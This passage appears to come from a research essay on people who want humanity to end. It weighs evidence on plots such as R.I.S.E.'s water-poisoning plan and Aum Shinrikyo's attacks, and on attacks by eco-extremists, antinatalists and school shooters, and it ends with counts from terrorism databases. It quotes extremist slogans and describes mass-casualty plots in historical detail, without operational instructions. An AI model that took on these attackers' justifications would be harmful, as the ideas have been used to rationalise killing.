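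Applying that ratio to people who want humanity to end would be risky. About half of those who had thought of shooting someone had an enemy in mind, and only a quarter named a stranger. Personal anger may fade in a day, while a belief about the value of human life can last for decades. Many Americans also have access to both guns and their enemies, so those who do not shoot have usually had the chance and decided against it. Nobody has had the chance to kill everyone, so a believer's failure to try is weaker evidence of whether they would.

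## Plots to kill most of humanity

Surveys can't reliably identify people who want humanity to end, so the alternative is to examine what people have planned and done. Very few plots have come close to aiming for human extinction. R.I.S.E., a tiny group in Chicago, planned in 1971 and 1972 to kill nearly everyone and repopulate the Earth. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the Tokyo subway attack, wanted to set off an apocalyptic war. Both groups expected some people to survive, so neither intended omnicide, the killing of every human being. Researchers have yet to document a practical attempt at it.

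### Sorting people by motive

Torres opened up this subject in the 2016 article *Who would destroy the world?* and returned to it in a 2018 paper on "omnicidal agents". The article doesn't list cases and the paper is mainly qualitative, so they are more useful for understanding motives than for counting people who acted on them. The article excludes most terrorists and states from those who would destroy the world because, like the Irish Republican Army, they need survivors to reach their goals. The Islamic State wanted Muslims to control the Middle East, so it needed Muslims to survive. North Korea's leaders may want to dominate the world, but an all-out nuclear exchange could ruin harvests everywhere and weaken their hold on power.

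Four kinds of people remain. The first two columns of the table follow Torres, and the other two give the nearest known cases.

| Kind of person | Why they might destroy the world | Nearest known case | How far it went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apocalyptic terrorists | The world must end in order to be saved | Aum Shinrikyo | Repeated attacks, including one that killed thirteen people |
| Ecoterrorists | The biosphere can survive only without humans | R.I.S.E. | Preparations, but no attack |
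| Negative utilitarians | Nobody suffers in an empty world | No plot against humanity as a whole | Arguments |
| Idiosyncratic killers | They want to kill as many people as possible before they die | School shooters | Attacks on single schools |

Torres wrote of "future ecoterrorists", although R.I.S.E. had made its plans 44 years earlier. Torres expected negative utilitarians to become dangerous only once small groups could obtain very powerful weapons. By 2023, Kallenborn and Ackerman had not seen any violent group or individual openly adopt negative utilitarianism. In 2025, the Palm Springs bomber used related arguments, but he attacked one clinic.

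Eric Harris, in the last row, was one of the two students who attacked Columbine High School in Colorado in 1999. He wrote in his journal that he wanted to wipe out mankind, but he had no plan that reached beyond the school and its surroundings. The journal is good evidence of what he felt, because he wrote it for himself before the attack. He therefore belongs in a count of people who have expressed a wish for humanity to die, but not in a count of plots against humanity.

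Kallenborn and Ackerman put the apocalyptic type in a wider category they call "cathartic utopianism", the belief that a corrupt world must perish so that a better one can begin. Most believers only wait for the end, and the danger comes from those who think they have to bring it about themselves. Kallenborn and Ackerman's examples include Heaven's Gate, an American group that expected to move on to a higher existence. Its members killed themselves in 1997 and attacked nobody else.

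Another of their examples, the Covenant, the Sword, and the Arm of the Lord, did plan to kill others. *Cult plans to poison US waters* describes this small survivalist group in the Arkansas mountains, whose members believed that punishing sinners would make the Messiah return sooner. In the 1980s the authorities found that the group had acquired a drum of poison, apparently for the water supplies of New York, Chicago and Washington. The drum probably held too little for even one city. Killing everyone in all three would still have left most of humanity alive, and the group expected the righteous to benefit.

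### R.I.S.E.

R.I.S.E. is the clearest case of a group that wanted to kill almost everyone for the sake of nature. Most of what is public about it comes from a chapter by W. Seth Carus, a researcher at the US National Defense University, in *Toxic Terror* (Tucker 2000), a book of twelve case studies of people who sought chemical or biological weapons between 1945 and 1998. Tucker, who edited the book, writes that the contributors used court documents, declassified government files and interviews with police, lawyers, judges and, where possible, the former terrorists. These sources are much more reliable than the newspaper stories that writers about terrorism had often used.

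Two teenage students, Allen Schwandner and Stephen Pera, founded R.I.S.E. *The Rise and Fall of R.I.S.E.* (Koerner, 2013) quotes a detailed case study that dates the group to about mid-November 1971. The name remains only partly explained, because a police informant remembered that the R stood for Reconstruction, the S for Society and the E for Extermination, but had forgotten what the I stood for.

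Schwandner set out the group's beliefs in a six-page manifesto, which he kept in a binder in his apartment. It began with the claim that humans were destroying themselves and the planet. He concluded that the environment could survive only if the human race died, apart from a select few who would live in harmony with nature. He also thought the world would be better if only a small group of people who agreed about how to deal with its problems lived in it. He planned for each recruit to choose a mate of the opposite sex, and reportedly imagined a final membership of eight couples.

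Schwandner's argument began with ecology, but protecting forests and rivers does not require reducing humanity to sixteen people, or that those sixteen agree with one another. Naess also thought there were far too many people, but the lowest population he considered was 100 million. Schwandner wanted a society without disagreement, and the state of the planet gave him a reason to kill everyone who might disagree. Unlike the ecologists who had merely welcomed famine or disease, he meant to cause the deaths himself.

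He was also not an antinatalist, since the survivors were supposed to have children, which followers of Benatar oppose. His plan seems closer to the disaster fantasy described in one statement on the Need for Chaos scale. If even a small fraction of the people who agreed with that statement were willing to act on it, there should be many more cases like R.I.S.E. on record.

The plan would have spared sixteen of the about 3.8 billion people alive in 1972. Humanity might have died out anyway, since the survivors' descendants would have been badly inbred and a single accident or epidemic could have killed the whole group. Schwandner doesn't seem to have intended extinction, and Kallenborn and Ackerman point out that his aim of leaving survivors ruled out methods that would have made the planet unable to support them.

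The founders' plan shrank as they got closer to acting. Carus (1998) states in *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* that the two intended to kill "most of the human race", but the plot that became famous was against Chicago's water supply. Chicago then had about 3.4 million inhabitants, fewer than one in a thousand of the people alive. The world's population was growing by about 75 million a year, so even if the plot had killed everyone in the city, that growth would have made up the loss in less than three weeks. The founders may have seen Chicago as only a beginning, but their ecological argument gave no reason to think that destroying one city would help the planet.

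Recruits exposed the R.I.S.E. plot. This was likely to happen, because the two founders needed fourteen others to make up the planned sixteen survivors, and each had to learn something of the plan before agreeing to it. Tucker describes the same weakness in political groups that consider chemical or biological weapons, where some members may object on moral grounds, leave and inform the police. The founders of R.I.S.E. were asking people to accept the deaths of nearly everyone they knew, which must have made objections more likely.

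Police arrested Schwandner and Pera in 1972, before they could mount an attack. A court released them on bail and they fled to Cuba, where, according to Koerner, they had a miserable time in prison. Pera eventually returned to the United States and received a light punishment, reportedly probation. Schwandner seems to have died in Cuba. A commenter on Koerner's post who claims to have known them both in Havana had heard only unconfirmed rumours that Schwandner died violently in a cell.

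The case study that Koerner quotes finds that some of what the pair had prepared could have caused serious harm, although newspapers at the time portrayed them as incompetent. Writers disagree about whether to call the plot an attempt. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* (Turner, Marinconz and Shimp, 2025) lists it as an attempt to contaminate Chicago's water, whereas *Biological Warfare and Bioterrorism*, a teaching unit on the history of such weapons, describes a group that failed to carry out its planned attacks before the arrests. The second description seems right, because R.I.S.E. is not among the five terrorist groups that Carus found had used or tried to use biological agents.

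There is good evidence of what Schwandner believed, because he wrote it down before he had any reason to impress a court. There is weaker evidence that Pera shared all of his beliefs, and of what the two could have done. They fled, which delayed any trial that might have tested the evidence. Nobody knows how far they would have got if their recruits had kept quiet.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo kept its secrets for longer and had far more money, so it is better evidence of how hard mass killing is for a determined group. Its beliefs had nothing to do with antinatalism or ecology. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, read deeply in apocalyptic literature and came to believe that Aum had to start the coming apocalypse, from which he would emerge as a new Christ. According to Kallenborn and Ackerman, the group turned to violence after failing to win seats in Japan's parliament. It sought chemical,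 biological and nuclear weapons, and a machine to cause earthquakes.

Carus describes a more political motive, saying that Aum wanted to murder large numbers of people to help it seize control of Japan. The two accounts are compatible, because a cult that expected to rule after a war would have had a reason to start one.

Unlike R.I.S.E., Aum was rich enough to recruit trained chemists from Japanese universities and build a three-storey plant for making chemical weapons. Carus compares its resources to those of some governments. Yet Tucker reports that it failed in ten attempts at biological attacks between 1990 and 1995. *Biological Warfare and Bioterrorism* mentions only two failed attacks and a third that was stopped, so the number of failures is uncertain. Several members, reportedly including Asahara, caught a disease that the cult was preparing as a weapon.

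Sources also disagree about the toll of the 1995 sarin attack. Tucker counts twelve deaths, and Kallenborn and Ackerman count thirteen. Estimates of the injured run from over a thousand to almost 6,000. Tucker thinks the attack probably killed fewer people than an ordinary bomb would have. He attributes the low toll to haste and crude methods, and believes a competent attack could have caused thousands of casualties.

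Part of that gap is between what Aum did and what it might have done with better work. The other part, which is far larger, is between a successful attack of that kind and the death of humanity. The world had about 5.7 billion people in 1995, so an attack that killed 5,700 would have killed one in a million. Sarin poisoning does not spread from person to person as an infection does, and a slightly better sarin attack would never have closed the larger gap. Kallenborn and Ackerman think that traditional microbiology was unlikely to have closed it either, even with great effort.

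Aum failed despite having money, scientists and several years, but this doesn't prove that another group would fail too. If each of Aum's ten biological attacks had an independent 26% chance of success, all ten would still fail about one time in twenty, since 0.74^10 is about 0.05. Ten failures therefore make a high chance of success per attempt implausible, but not a modest one. The attempts were also not really independent, because the same people could repeat the same mistake, so they are weaker evidence about other groups.

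*Biological Warfare and Bioterrorism* suggests why a rich group might do so badly. Terrorists rarely carry out long research projects, and some of the necessary skill can be learned only by working beside people who already have it. A group can gain skill by recruiting, but every recruit makes secrecy harder. R.I.S.E. failed because it did not stay secret long enough to find out whether it had the skill. Aum kept trying for five years, so its failures are better evidence about skill.

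The most skilled organisations were states, which had no wish to end humanity. One branch of the Soviet biological weapons programme employed an estimated 30,000 people or more. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) finds no evidence that any state programme directly tried to develop or use biological weapons that could threaten humanity's existence, but warns that deterrence might give governments a reason to do so in less stable times.

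### Plots that nobody noticed

Aum's failures also show how easily a plot can go unrecorded. In late June 1993, people living near the cult's eight-storey headquarters in the Kameido district of Tokyo complained of a foul smell. *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993* (2004) reports that health officials registered 41 complaints on 30 June, some from people who had lost their appetite or vomited. The officials asked to inspect the building, but Aum's members refused. They then took air samples outside, watched the building and found no obvious danger beyond the nuisance. Another 118 complaints arrived the next day. The police already suspected the cult of abducting former members and opponents, but they lacked strong evidence of a crime and had not restricted its activities.

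Officials had stood next to a biological attack without recognizing it. If Aum had given up that summer, the public record of the attack might consist only of complaints about a smell. Foreign governments did no better. Carus notes that US intelligence officials ignored Aum's rise altogether, although the cult was openly hostile to the United States.

A successful attack can also take years to enter the literature. In 1984 the Rajneeshees, a religious commune in Oregon, made an estimated 751 people ill by contaminating restaurant food, hoping to keep voters away from a local election. Carus notes that the first official account did not appear until 1997. The Rajneeshees wanted the outbreak to seem natural, and he finds that nearly all attackers who use biological agents try to keep it secret. People who wanted to kill everyone would also have reason to keep quiet, since an early warning would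 help their victims.

Carus's inventory is the broadest list of such cases, though he calls it "clearly incomplete". It covers 269 alleged twentieth-century cases in which terrorists, criminals or governments used, acquired, threatened to use or took an interest in biological agents. Terrorists were involved in 54, and he could substantiate only 27 of those. Terrorists apparently obtained a biological agent in eight cases, five groups used one or tried to, and only the Rajneeshees are known to have made anybody ill. He names R.I.S.E. and Aum as groups that clearly wanted mass murder. His table of motives lists mass murder for four terrorist cases but only three cases across all perpetrators, which is presumably a mistake.

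The inventory grew as Carus worked on it. He first thought that only three of twelve terrorist cases dated from the 1990s, but in the 2001 revision the figure was 19 of 27. Some of the change came from real events and from hoaxes that followed the publicity about Tokyo, and some came from further research. Since one person could change the inventory so much by looking harder, it is probably still incomplete. It also leaves out plots that relied on other weapons or began after 2000.

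Some people have talked about destroying the world without becoming the subject of a case study. In 1997 the FBI director, Louis Freeh, told a Senate committee that the bureau had dealt with "apocalyptic-type threats which actually advocate destruction of the world", but he gave no number. He added that most of the threats the bureau received included little detail about how the attack would happen, so it had judged them technically infeasible. His testimony is probably the closest thing to an official record of people who said they wanted the world to end, but it doesn't show how many were joking, delusional or serious.

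Overcounting is common too. *The History of Biological Weapons Use* (Carus, 2015) concludes that some supposed attacks never took place or have little evidence behind them. The former CIA agent's story about secret Earth First! laboratories would have been counted as a third plot against humanity if researchers had believed it. According to Tucker, about 80% of alleged cases of chemical or biological terrorism were hoaxes. Counting every allegation would therefore overestimate how often people plot to kill on this scale, though a count limited to convictions would miss failed and abandoned plots.

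### What two cases can support

Two cases would be too few to estimate precisely how often such groups form, even if no others went undetected. If two groups like R.I.S.E. and Aum appeared in the twentieth century, and such groups form independently at a steady rate, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one in four centuries to seven per century. At seven per century, about 3% of centuries would still have two or fewer. Undetected cases would raise the estimate; if only one plot in four comes to light, two known plots suggest about eight in total.

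Kallenborn and Ackerman also caution that failed plots may be a poor guide to a successful one. Schwandner recruited people who informed on him, and a more careful person might recruit nobody. A group with Aum's money but better judgement might choose other methods. Plots become known partly because somebody made a mistake, so known plotters are probably less competent or less discreet than those who were never discovered.

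A plot that killed a million people or 10% of humanity would leave many survivors to describe it, unlike one that killed everyone. If small groups had often come close to killing everyone, there should be some partial successes of that size. There are none, and the worst attack by either group killed thirteen people. The strongest conclusion the record allows about ability is that small groups have not often come close to killing everyone. Undetected plots don't weaken it much, because a million murders would not go unnoticed. It holds only for the tools that people had at the time.

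The record is less reassuring about motive. In the R.I.S.E. case, a teenager reasoned from concern for nature to killing nearly everyone, wrote the argument down and began to prepare, all before the internet could have supplied the argument. Tucker, writing after the Tokyo attack, noted that many commentators saw religious and other non-political mass killers as new, although such groups had existed for decades and specialists had mostly ignored them.

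Predictions drawn from these cases have a poor record. In 1998 Clinton administration officials reportedly told senators in a closed hearing that a terrorist attack with such weapons was highly likely within ten years. Carus wrote that some group seemed increasingly likely to become able to cause massive casualties with biological agents. Later in 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI blamed a government scientist, whose supposed motives were unrelated to ending humanity. No attack on the scale that Carus feared followed.

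## Attacks by adherents on narrower targets

R.I.S.E. never attacked anyone, and Aum Shinrikyo had other reasons for killing. The people who did act on hostility to births, industry or humanity chose much smaller targets, including a timber lobbyist, a television company, a bus stop and a fertility clinic. Most of them left written explanations, so their stated beliefs are easy to document. Their motives are less certain, because people who expect to die or become famous often write for an audience, and a doctrine is a more flattering explanation than loneliness or a grudge.

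### Kaczynski's public and private reasons

Theodore Kaczynski posted or planted sixteen bombs between May 1978 and April 1995, killing three people and injuring 23. He killed Hugh Scrutton, who owned a computer shop in Sacramento, in 1985; Thomas Mosser, an advertising executive, at his home in New Jersey in 1994; and Gilbert Murray, president of a timber industry association in California, who opened a parcel addressed to his predecessor in 1995. Most of the other targets were academics or people connected with aviation. In 1979 a bomb in the hold of an airliner filled the cabin with smoke and forced an emergency landing. Kaczynski was willing to kill dozens of strangers at once, since this bomb could have killed everyone on board if it had worked as he intended.

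In his letters to newspapers, Kaczynski presented the victims as servants of the industrial system. He wrote that he had killed Mosser because Mosser's firm had helped the oil company Exxon repair its reputation after a tanker spill. But in a private journal entry from 1971, seven years before the first bomb, he called his motive "simply personal revenge" and wrote that he did not expect to accomplish anything. He added that publicity might turn people against technology, though the crime might also repel them. FBI agents found the journals when they searched his Montana cabin in 1996, and prosecutors later quoted the entry.

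Kaczynski's journal is better evidence than his letters because he didn't write it for a newspaper. But it doesn't show that his ideology was a pretence. He thought that technological society had damaged his life, so he used the same theory to explain his unhappiness and to decide whom to punish. His later memories are less reliable. In a 1999 interview he traced his decision to take revenge to the summer of 1983, when he found a new road through his favourite piece of wild country, but he had already sent seven bombs by then.

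He pleaded guilty in 1998 after trying to stop his lawyers from presenting him as mentally ill. The court's psychiatrist had provisionally diagnosed him with paranoid schizophrenia but found him fit to stand trial. He died in prison in 2023.

### What courts have established about ITS

The Mexican eco-extremist group ITS is much harder to assess because it claimed far more attacks than anyone has proved it carried out. One of its first claims was for a parcel bomb that injured two professors at a Monterrey Institute of Technology campus near Mexico City in August 2011. The bombing certainly happened, and ITS explained it with a long criticism of nanotechnology, but no court seems to have convicted anyone of it.

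The best-established attacks took place in Chile. In January 2017 a parcel bomb injured Óscar Landerretche, the chairman of the state copper company Codelco, at his home. In January 2019 a bomb at a bus stop in Santiago injured five people. ITS's Chilean branch claimed both attacks in communiqués written on behalf of a group, but a Santiago court later convicted one man, Camilo Gajardo, of carrying them out. The court also convicted him of sending a parcel bomb to the head of the city's metro, and sentenced him to decades in prison.

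ITS also falsely claimed to have killed Lesvy Berlín Osorio, a young woman who died on the campus of the National Autonomous University of Mexico in May 2017. Two years later a Mexican court convicted her boyfriend of the murder. In December 2018 the Wild Secret Society, a Brazilian group linked to ITS, supposedly threatened to attack Jair Bolsonaro's inauguration as president, which went ahead without an attack.

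Lubrano's figure of 48 claimed attacks therefore measures ITS's publicity more than its violence. The Chilean convictions cover six injuries and no deaths. The true total is probably higher, since police in Mexico solve few crimes. But ITS falsely took credit for a stranger's murder, so its other claims should not be believed without evidence. This also suggests that its members wanted to seem terrifying, since taking credit for a private killing would do nothing to damage industrial civilisation.

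### A television company and a fertility clinic

On 1 September 2010, James Lee walked into the headquarters of Discovery Communications in Silver Spring, Maryland, with explosives strapped to his body and took three people hostage. Police shot him dead after nearly four hours, and the hostages escaped unharmed. Lee had posted his demands online beforehand, so his motive is unusually well documented. He wanted the company's channels to stop celebrating the birth of "parasitic human infants" and to broadcast programmes that would persuade people to stop having children.

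Lee had also protested outside the same building in 2008, where police arrested him. He was put on probation and ordered to keep away, and he reportedly went back about two weeks after the probation ended. He had therefore held his grievance against the company for at least two years, which makes it unlikely that he adopted the ideology only to justify an impulsive act. Although he hated human reproduction, his plan depended on persuading people, because his demands assumed that a television channel could change what millions of them wanted.

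Guy Edward Bartkus, a 25-year-old from Twentynine Palms, California, also attacked a symbol of birth. On 17 May 2025, his car exploded outside American Reproductive Centers, a fertility clinic in Palm Springs. Only Bartkus died. Hernandez (2025) reported in *FBI says primary suspect in California fertility clinic bombing likely died* that the blast injured four people and scattered debris across 250 yards, and that investigators thought Bartkus had tried to livestream it. The clinic was closed, and its staff and embryos were unharmed. The FBI had not known of Bartkus before the attack.

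The evidence for his motive comes from his website, recordings and posts. Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz (2025), in *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs*, quote a recording in which he called himself "anti-life" and described IVF as "kind of the epitome of pro-life ideology". Baumgartner quotes his stated aim of "sterilizing this planet of the disease we call life". These beliefs explain the choice of a fertility clinic well, whereas a wish only to die, or to kill as many strangers as possible, would have given him no reason to attack one at the weekend. Investigators had not explained why he chose that particular clinic.

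By early June 2025, investigators had not said whether he meant to die in the explosion. But he wrote that he and his closest friend, who had died a few weeks earlier, had expected that if one of them died, the other would soon follow. He also recommended that people die in a way that was "preferably peaceful rather than some disease or accident", which Baumgartner finds ironic given that the explosion injured other people.

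Efilism alone doesn't explain the suicide, because someone with a duty to prevent as many births as possible could do more by staying alive. Promortalism does recommend an early death, but a suicidal person can also use it to justify a wish he already has, which makes the causes harder to separate. Bartkus may have reached the belief through argument, or it may have appealed to him because he already wanted to die. Probably both happened, since he was grieving and had spent a long time with the ideas.

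The alleged accomplice, Daniel Park, had held such beliefs for longer. Ding and colleagues report that Park, a 32-year-old from the Seattle area, had posted in an antinatalist forum on Reddit for nearly a decade, and that relatives remembered him making "pro-mortalist" statements since high school. According to prosecutors, he supplied Bartkus with chemicals and stayed with him for about two weeks in early 2025. That March, Park posted that he was looking for fellow antinatalists in Washington state to "start some protests or just any in-person events", but nobody replied publicly.

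Four days after the bombing, Park left for Poland, which returned him to the United States. Federal agents arrested him on 3 June 2025. He died in a federal jail in Los Angeles on 24 June, reportedly by suicide, so he never stood trial. Both men who could have explained the plan are dead, and the allegations against Park, though detailed, come only from prosecutors.

Park's case suggests that an ideology can contribute to an attack by bringing people together, which a search for a single motive tends to miss. The two men met in antinatalist forums, and an FBI official described them as bonding over a "shared belief that people shouldn't exist". Whatever made each of them willing to act, their shared antinatalism put a man who wanted to attack in touch with one who, according to prosecutors, was ready to help. Without a common ideology, they would have been much less likely to find each other.

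### Shooters who wrote that they hated humanity

Only some of the mass shooters whom journalists describe as hating humanity left documents that show it. Eric Harris expressed this hatred in a journal he kept before he and another student killed thirteen people at Columbine High School on 20 April 1999. Pekka-Eric Auvinen shot dead eight people at Jokela High School in Finland on 7 November 2007 and then killed himself. He had posted a manifesto online, described his attack as a one-man war against humanity and appeared in a video wearing a shirt that read "Humanity is overrated". A Finnish commission investigating the shooting found that other pupils had bullied him for years and that he had received medication for depression and panic.

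Two recent American school shootings look similar. On 16 December 2024, Natalie Rupnow, aged 15, killed a teacher and a student and wounded six other people at Abundant Life Christian School in Madison, Wisconsin, before killing herself. Police found a six-page text titled "War Against Humanity" in her bedroom. In it she called humanity "filth", complained about her father's drinking, wrote that her mother was not in her life and praised earlier school shooters. On 22 January 2025, Solomon Henderson, aged 17, killed a girl and injured another student at Antioch High School in Nashville before killing himself. Baumgartner notes that Henderson's manifesto included the phrase "NO LIVES MATTER" among expressions of racial hatred.

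Adam Lanza killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut in December 2012. Bartkus linked to a transcript of videos that people attribute to Lanza, but Lanza does not belong with these attackers because the state's investigation found no conclusive motive.

All four documented shooters attacked their own schools. Someone who objected to humanity as such could have attacked people anywhere, and a believer in Benatar's asymmetry would have no particular reason to target teenagers. The shooters chose places where they knew people and had been unhappy, which suggests personal grievance. Baumgartner also thinks that Rupnow and Henderson hoped to join the killers whom people admire online. Rupnow wore a shirt of a band that Harris had liked. Her text is good evidence that she despised people but weak evidence that a belief about humanity motivated her attack.

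### An attack meant to prevent extinction

Daniel Moreno-Gama, the suspect in a 2026 attack, wrote about human extinction but, unlike Bartkus, wanted to prevent it. Prosecutors say that at about four in the morning on 10 April, he threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that it set an outside gate alight. Less than an hour later, he allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, about three miles away, and threatened to burn it down. Nobody was hurt at either place.

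The evidence for his motive is a document that police say they found on him. The federal complaint quotes his warning of "our impending extinction" by AI. According to *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, he argued for killing the heads of AI companies and their investors, listed names and addresses, admitted to trying to kill the chief executive and invited others to join his movement. He emailed a version of the document to staff at his former college in Texas the same day.

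If the allegations are true, the man accused of attacking Altman's home accepted killing a few people to save humanity. A researcher searching manifestos for the word "extinction" would group him with Bartkus, but he would have every reason to refuse a weapon that killed everyone. He seems to have blamed AI rather than industry in general, but his reasoning resembles Kaczynski's belief that an early disaster could prevent a worse one. Many people fear that AI could end humanity, and almost all of them respond with research or campaigning. Anger at AI is also not always about extinction. Four days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 shots into the house of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note that read "No Data Centers".

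Moreno-Gama, who was 20 at the time, faces federal and state charges. Federal prosecutors charged him with attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries between five and twenty years in prison, and with possessing an unregistered firearm. The state charges include two counts of attempted murder (San Francisco District Attorney, *Texas Man Charged With Two Counts of Attempted Murder*, 2026). He pleaded not guilty in state court on 5 May (Associated Press, 2026). In June police were looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel to request a late checkout and who they thought might have helped him (Maxwell, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, 2026).

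His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), the court heard on 8 July that he has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which replaces prosecution with treatment, but that the defence was not seeking it for the time being. The judge set the preliminary hearing, at which prosecutors must show they have enough evidence for a trial, for 19 August 2026. The defendant had not been convicted when the judge set that date.

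Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* quotes the defence lawyer's accusation that prosecutors are "turning a vandalism case into an attempted murder". A political motive would help the prosecution, while mental illness would help the defence. The US attorney has said he will treat the case as domestic terrorism if the evidence shows an attempt to change policy or coerce officials. The two explanations could both be true, because a person in psychosis can still plan a journey, write a document and choose a target that fits his beliefs.

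### What attack databases count

Individual cases can't show how common such violence is. The University of Maryland's Global Terrorism Database lists 181,691 attacks worldwide between 1970 and 2017, but it does not record the attackers' ideology, so anyone who wants a total for environmental extremism has to construct one.

One way to find these attacks is to search the database's group names, motives and summaries for terms such as "animal", "earth", "forest", "hunt" and "tree", then sort the results by hand, because a search for "tree" also finds "street". This finds 252 attacks by 25 organisations, or about one in every 720 attacks in the database. Arson and sabotage against buildings and equipment account for 192 of them, bombings for 32 and unarmed assaults for 19. Only seven are classed as assassinations, a category that includes failed attempts. The United States had 185 of the attacks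 and the United Kingdom 30.

Most of this violence came from people who wanted to protect animals or forests, not to end humanity. The two best-known groups, the Animal Liberation Front and the Earth Liberation Front, tried to cost businesses money and had guidelines against hurting anyone. In 1998 a cell that combined the two burned down part of a ski resort in Vail, Colorado, to stop it expanding into lynx habitat. An increase in such attacks would be weak evidence that more people want humanity to end.

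The search also misses some attacks, including those by the Band of Mercy, a British animal rights group of the early 1970s, although the database covers those years. Counting by organisation tends to exclude lone attackers such as Lee. The database's definition of terrorism requires a political, economic, religious or social goal, so a coder who believed ITS's statement that it had no goal might leave the group out, while another might include every attack it claimed.

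The number of deaths depends even more on such choices. Each row below adds a group of attackers that researchers could reasonably include or exclude.

| Choice | Deaths added |
|---|---|
| Count the two Liberation Fronts | None known |
| Add Kaczynski, as an enemy of industry | 3 |
| Add Volkert van der Graaf, an environmental activist who shot the Dutch politician Pim Fortuyn in 2002 | 1 |
| Add attackers who died in their own attacks (Lee and Bartkus) | 2 |
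| Add the gunmen at Christchurch, New Zealand, and El Paso, Texas, in 2019 | 74 |

The total therefore ranges from zero to 80, even before anyone decides which of ITS's claims to believe. Van der Graaf told the court that he had acted to protect Muslims and other vulnerable groups, so he would be included if attacks were coded by the killer's background but not if they were coded by motive. The fourth row reflects the fact that the database counts dead attackers among the fatalities. The last row makes the largest difference. The Christchurch gunman called himself an eco-fascist and the El Paso gunman complained about environmental damage, but both chose victims by religion or ethnic origin and wanted a society of their own kind to survive.

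None of these totals is a count of people killed to bring about human extinction. That number is zero so far, since Bartkus, the only attacker in the table who wanted all life to end, killed only himself. Depending on which cases are counted, it could be accurate to say that environmental extremists have killed 80 people or that they have killed nobody, so either claim is nearly useless without its list of cases.

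### Nihilistic violent extremism

The police category of nihilistic violent extremism might seem to fit Bartkus better. In Senate testimony on the FBI's budget, Director Kash Patel (2026) applied the term to violence or threats of violence that serve a political, social or religious goal rooted in "hatred of society at large" and a wish to see society collapse. He named it and anarchist violence as the greatest domestic extremist threat to the United States.

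The American definition requires a goal, but the EU Counter-Terrorism Coordinator's *Nihilistic extremist violence* (2025) describes violence that is "not driven by an ideological coherent goal", but by the glorification of violence itself. The Luxembourg Police's *Europol-led action against nihilistic violent extremist network "The Com"* (2026) reports that the latest terrorism assessment by Europol, the EU's police agency, instead calls nihilistic violent extremism "a destabilising ideology", in which only some subgroups and individuals explicitly want to undermine society.

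An online network called 764, part of a wider scene called the Com, strongly influenced the category. Its members befriend children and teenagers, obtain compromising material and blackmail them into further abuse or self-harm. Baumgartner quotes US court documents that attribute to the network a "common purpose of destroying civilized society". Some members may share that aim, but a teenager can blackmail a child to win other members' approval without having any view about civilisation. According to the EU note, the people in these circles are mainly minors and young adults, and the offences range from sexual abuse to murder.

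American prosecutors have a reason to emphasise the ideology, since US law defines domestic terrorism partly by its political purpose. Child protection officers could describe the same conduct as organised abuse. Each description may be right for different members of one group, which is the main reason the category includes such different people.

Figures on the FBI's work against nihilistic violent extremism are hard to interpret. *FBI's Patel confirms 1,700 domestic terrorism cases being investigated* (Phillips, 2025) quotes Patel telling senators in September 2025 that "a large chunk" of those 1,700 investigations concerned nihilistic violent extremism. The Daily Wire reported that arrests resulting from the FBI's work in this area, including arrests by state and foreign police, rose by 490% in the 2025 fiscal year. The percentage alone does not show the scale, since a rise from 10 arrests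 to 59 and a rise from 100 to 590 are both increases of 490%. Patel's 2026 testimony refers to "a steady increase" in cases opened since 2025 but gives no number.

Some of the rise may come from relabelling. A new category starts near zero and grows as agents learn to use it, even if the conduct it describes stays the same. The Washington Examiner's *FBI sees dramatic rise in ‘nihilistic violent extremism’ arrests this year* gives some evidence of this, because it reports that arrests related to 764, which it says accounts for most of the cases, rose only 20%. If so, the two percentages are unlikely to measure the same thing over the same period.

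The best absolute figure is Patel's count of more than 300 cases involving 764 nationwide. Baumgartner's earlier figure of more than 250 such cases at each of the FBI's 55 field offices in 2025 would make at least 13,750. More likely, all 55 offices were involved in a total of about 250. An FBI spokesman told The Daily Wire that 764 cases are a subset of the category, so the full number of nihilistic cases must be larger. These figures don't measure how many of the suspects want humanity to end.

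Europe has no equivalent figure. Europol keeps no statistics on nihilistic violence because it is hard to define, according to an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2026). Across all ideologies, EU countries recorded 45 terrorist attacks in 2025, including about half that police foiled or that failed. Six people died. Police arrested 486 suspects, about a third of them under 18. Jihadists accounted for 24 of the attacks and more than 70% of the arrests, so all other causes combined accounted for at most 21 attacks.

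Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026) has separate chapters on jihadist, right-wing, left-wing and anarchist, and separatist terrorism. A bomber like Bartkus would fit none of these categories, but the report's findings about motive would fit him. Europol's *When violence shapes identities in a larger pool of perpetrators* (2026), which announced the report, describes a significant number of attackers for whom violence has become a way of gaining "identity, recognition, and belonging". ASIS International, an association of security professionals, summarises the report as finding that ideological commitment increasingly coexists with personal grievance in every kind of terrorism Europol tracks. Extremists who want to end human life are therefore not unusual in having mixed motives.

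### What the ideas explain and what they don't

Ideology alone can't explain these attacks, because far more people hold these beliefs than act on them. Even a small forum contains many people who agree with Bartkus's premises, and Park had apparently agreed with them since his schooldays without attacking anyone. Something else must explain which believers act and when. In Bartkus's case the obvious candidate is the death of his friend.

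But despair alone doesn't explain the attacks either, since far more people lose a friend, endure bullying or suffer from depression than ever hurt anyone. The cases are easier to understand if despair or anger made the attackers willing to do something drastic and the doctrine influenced what they did. Without the doctrine, an attacker might have chosen a different target, died by suicide without attacking anyone, or done the same thing. Nobody can tell which from a single case, and most of the people who could answer questions about it are dead.

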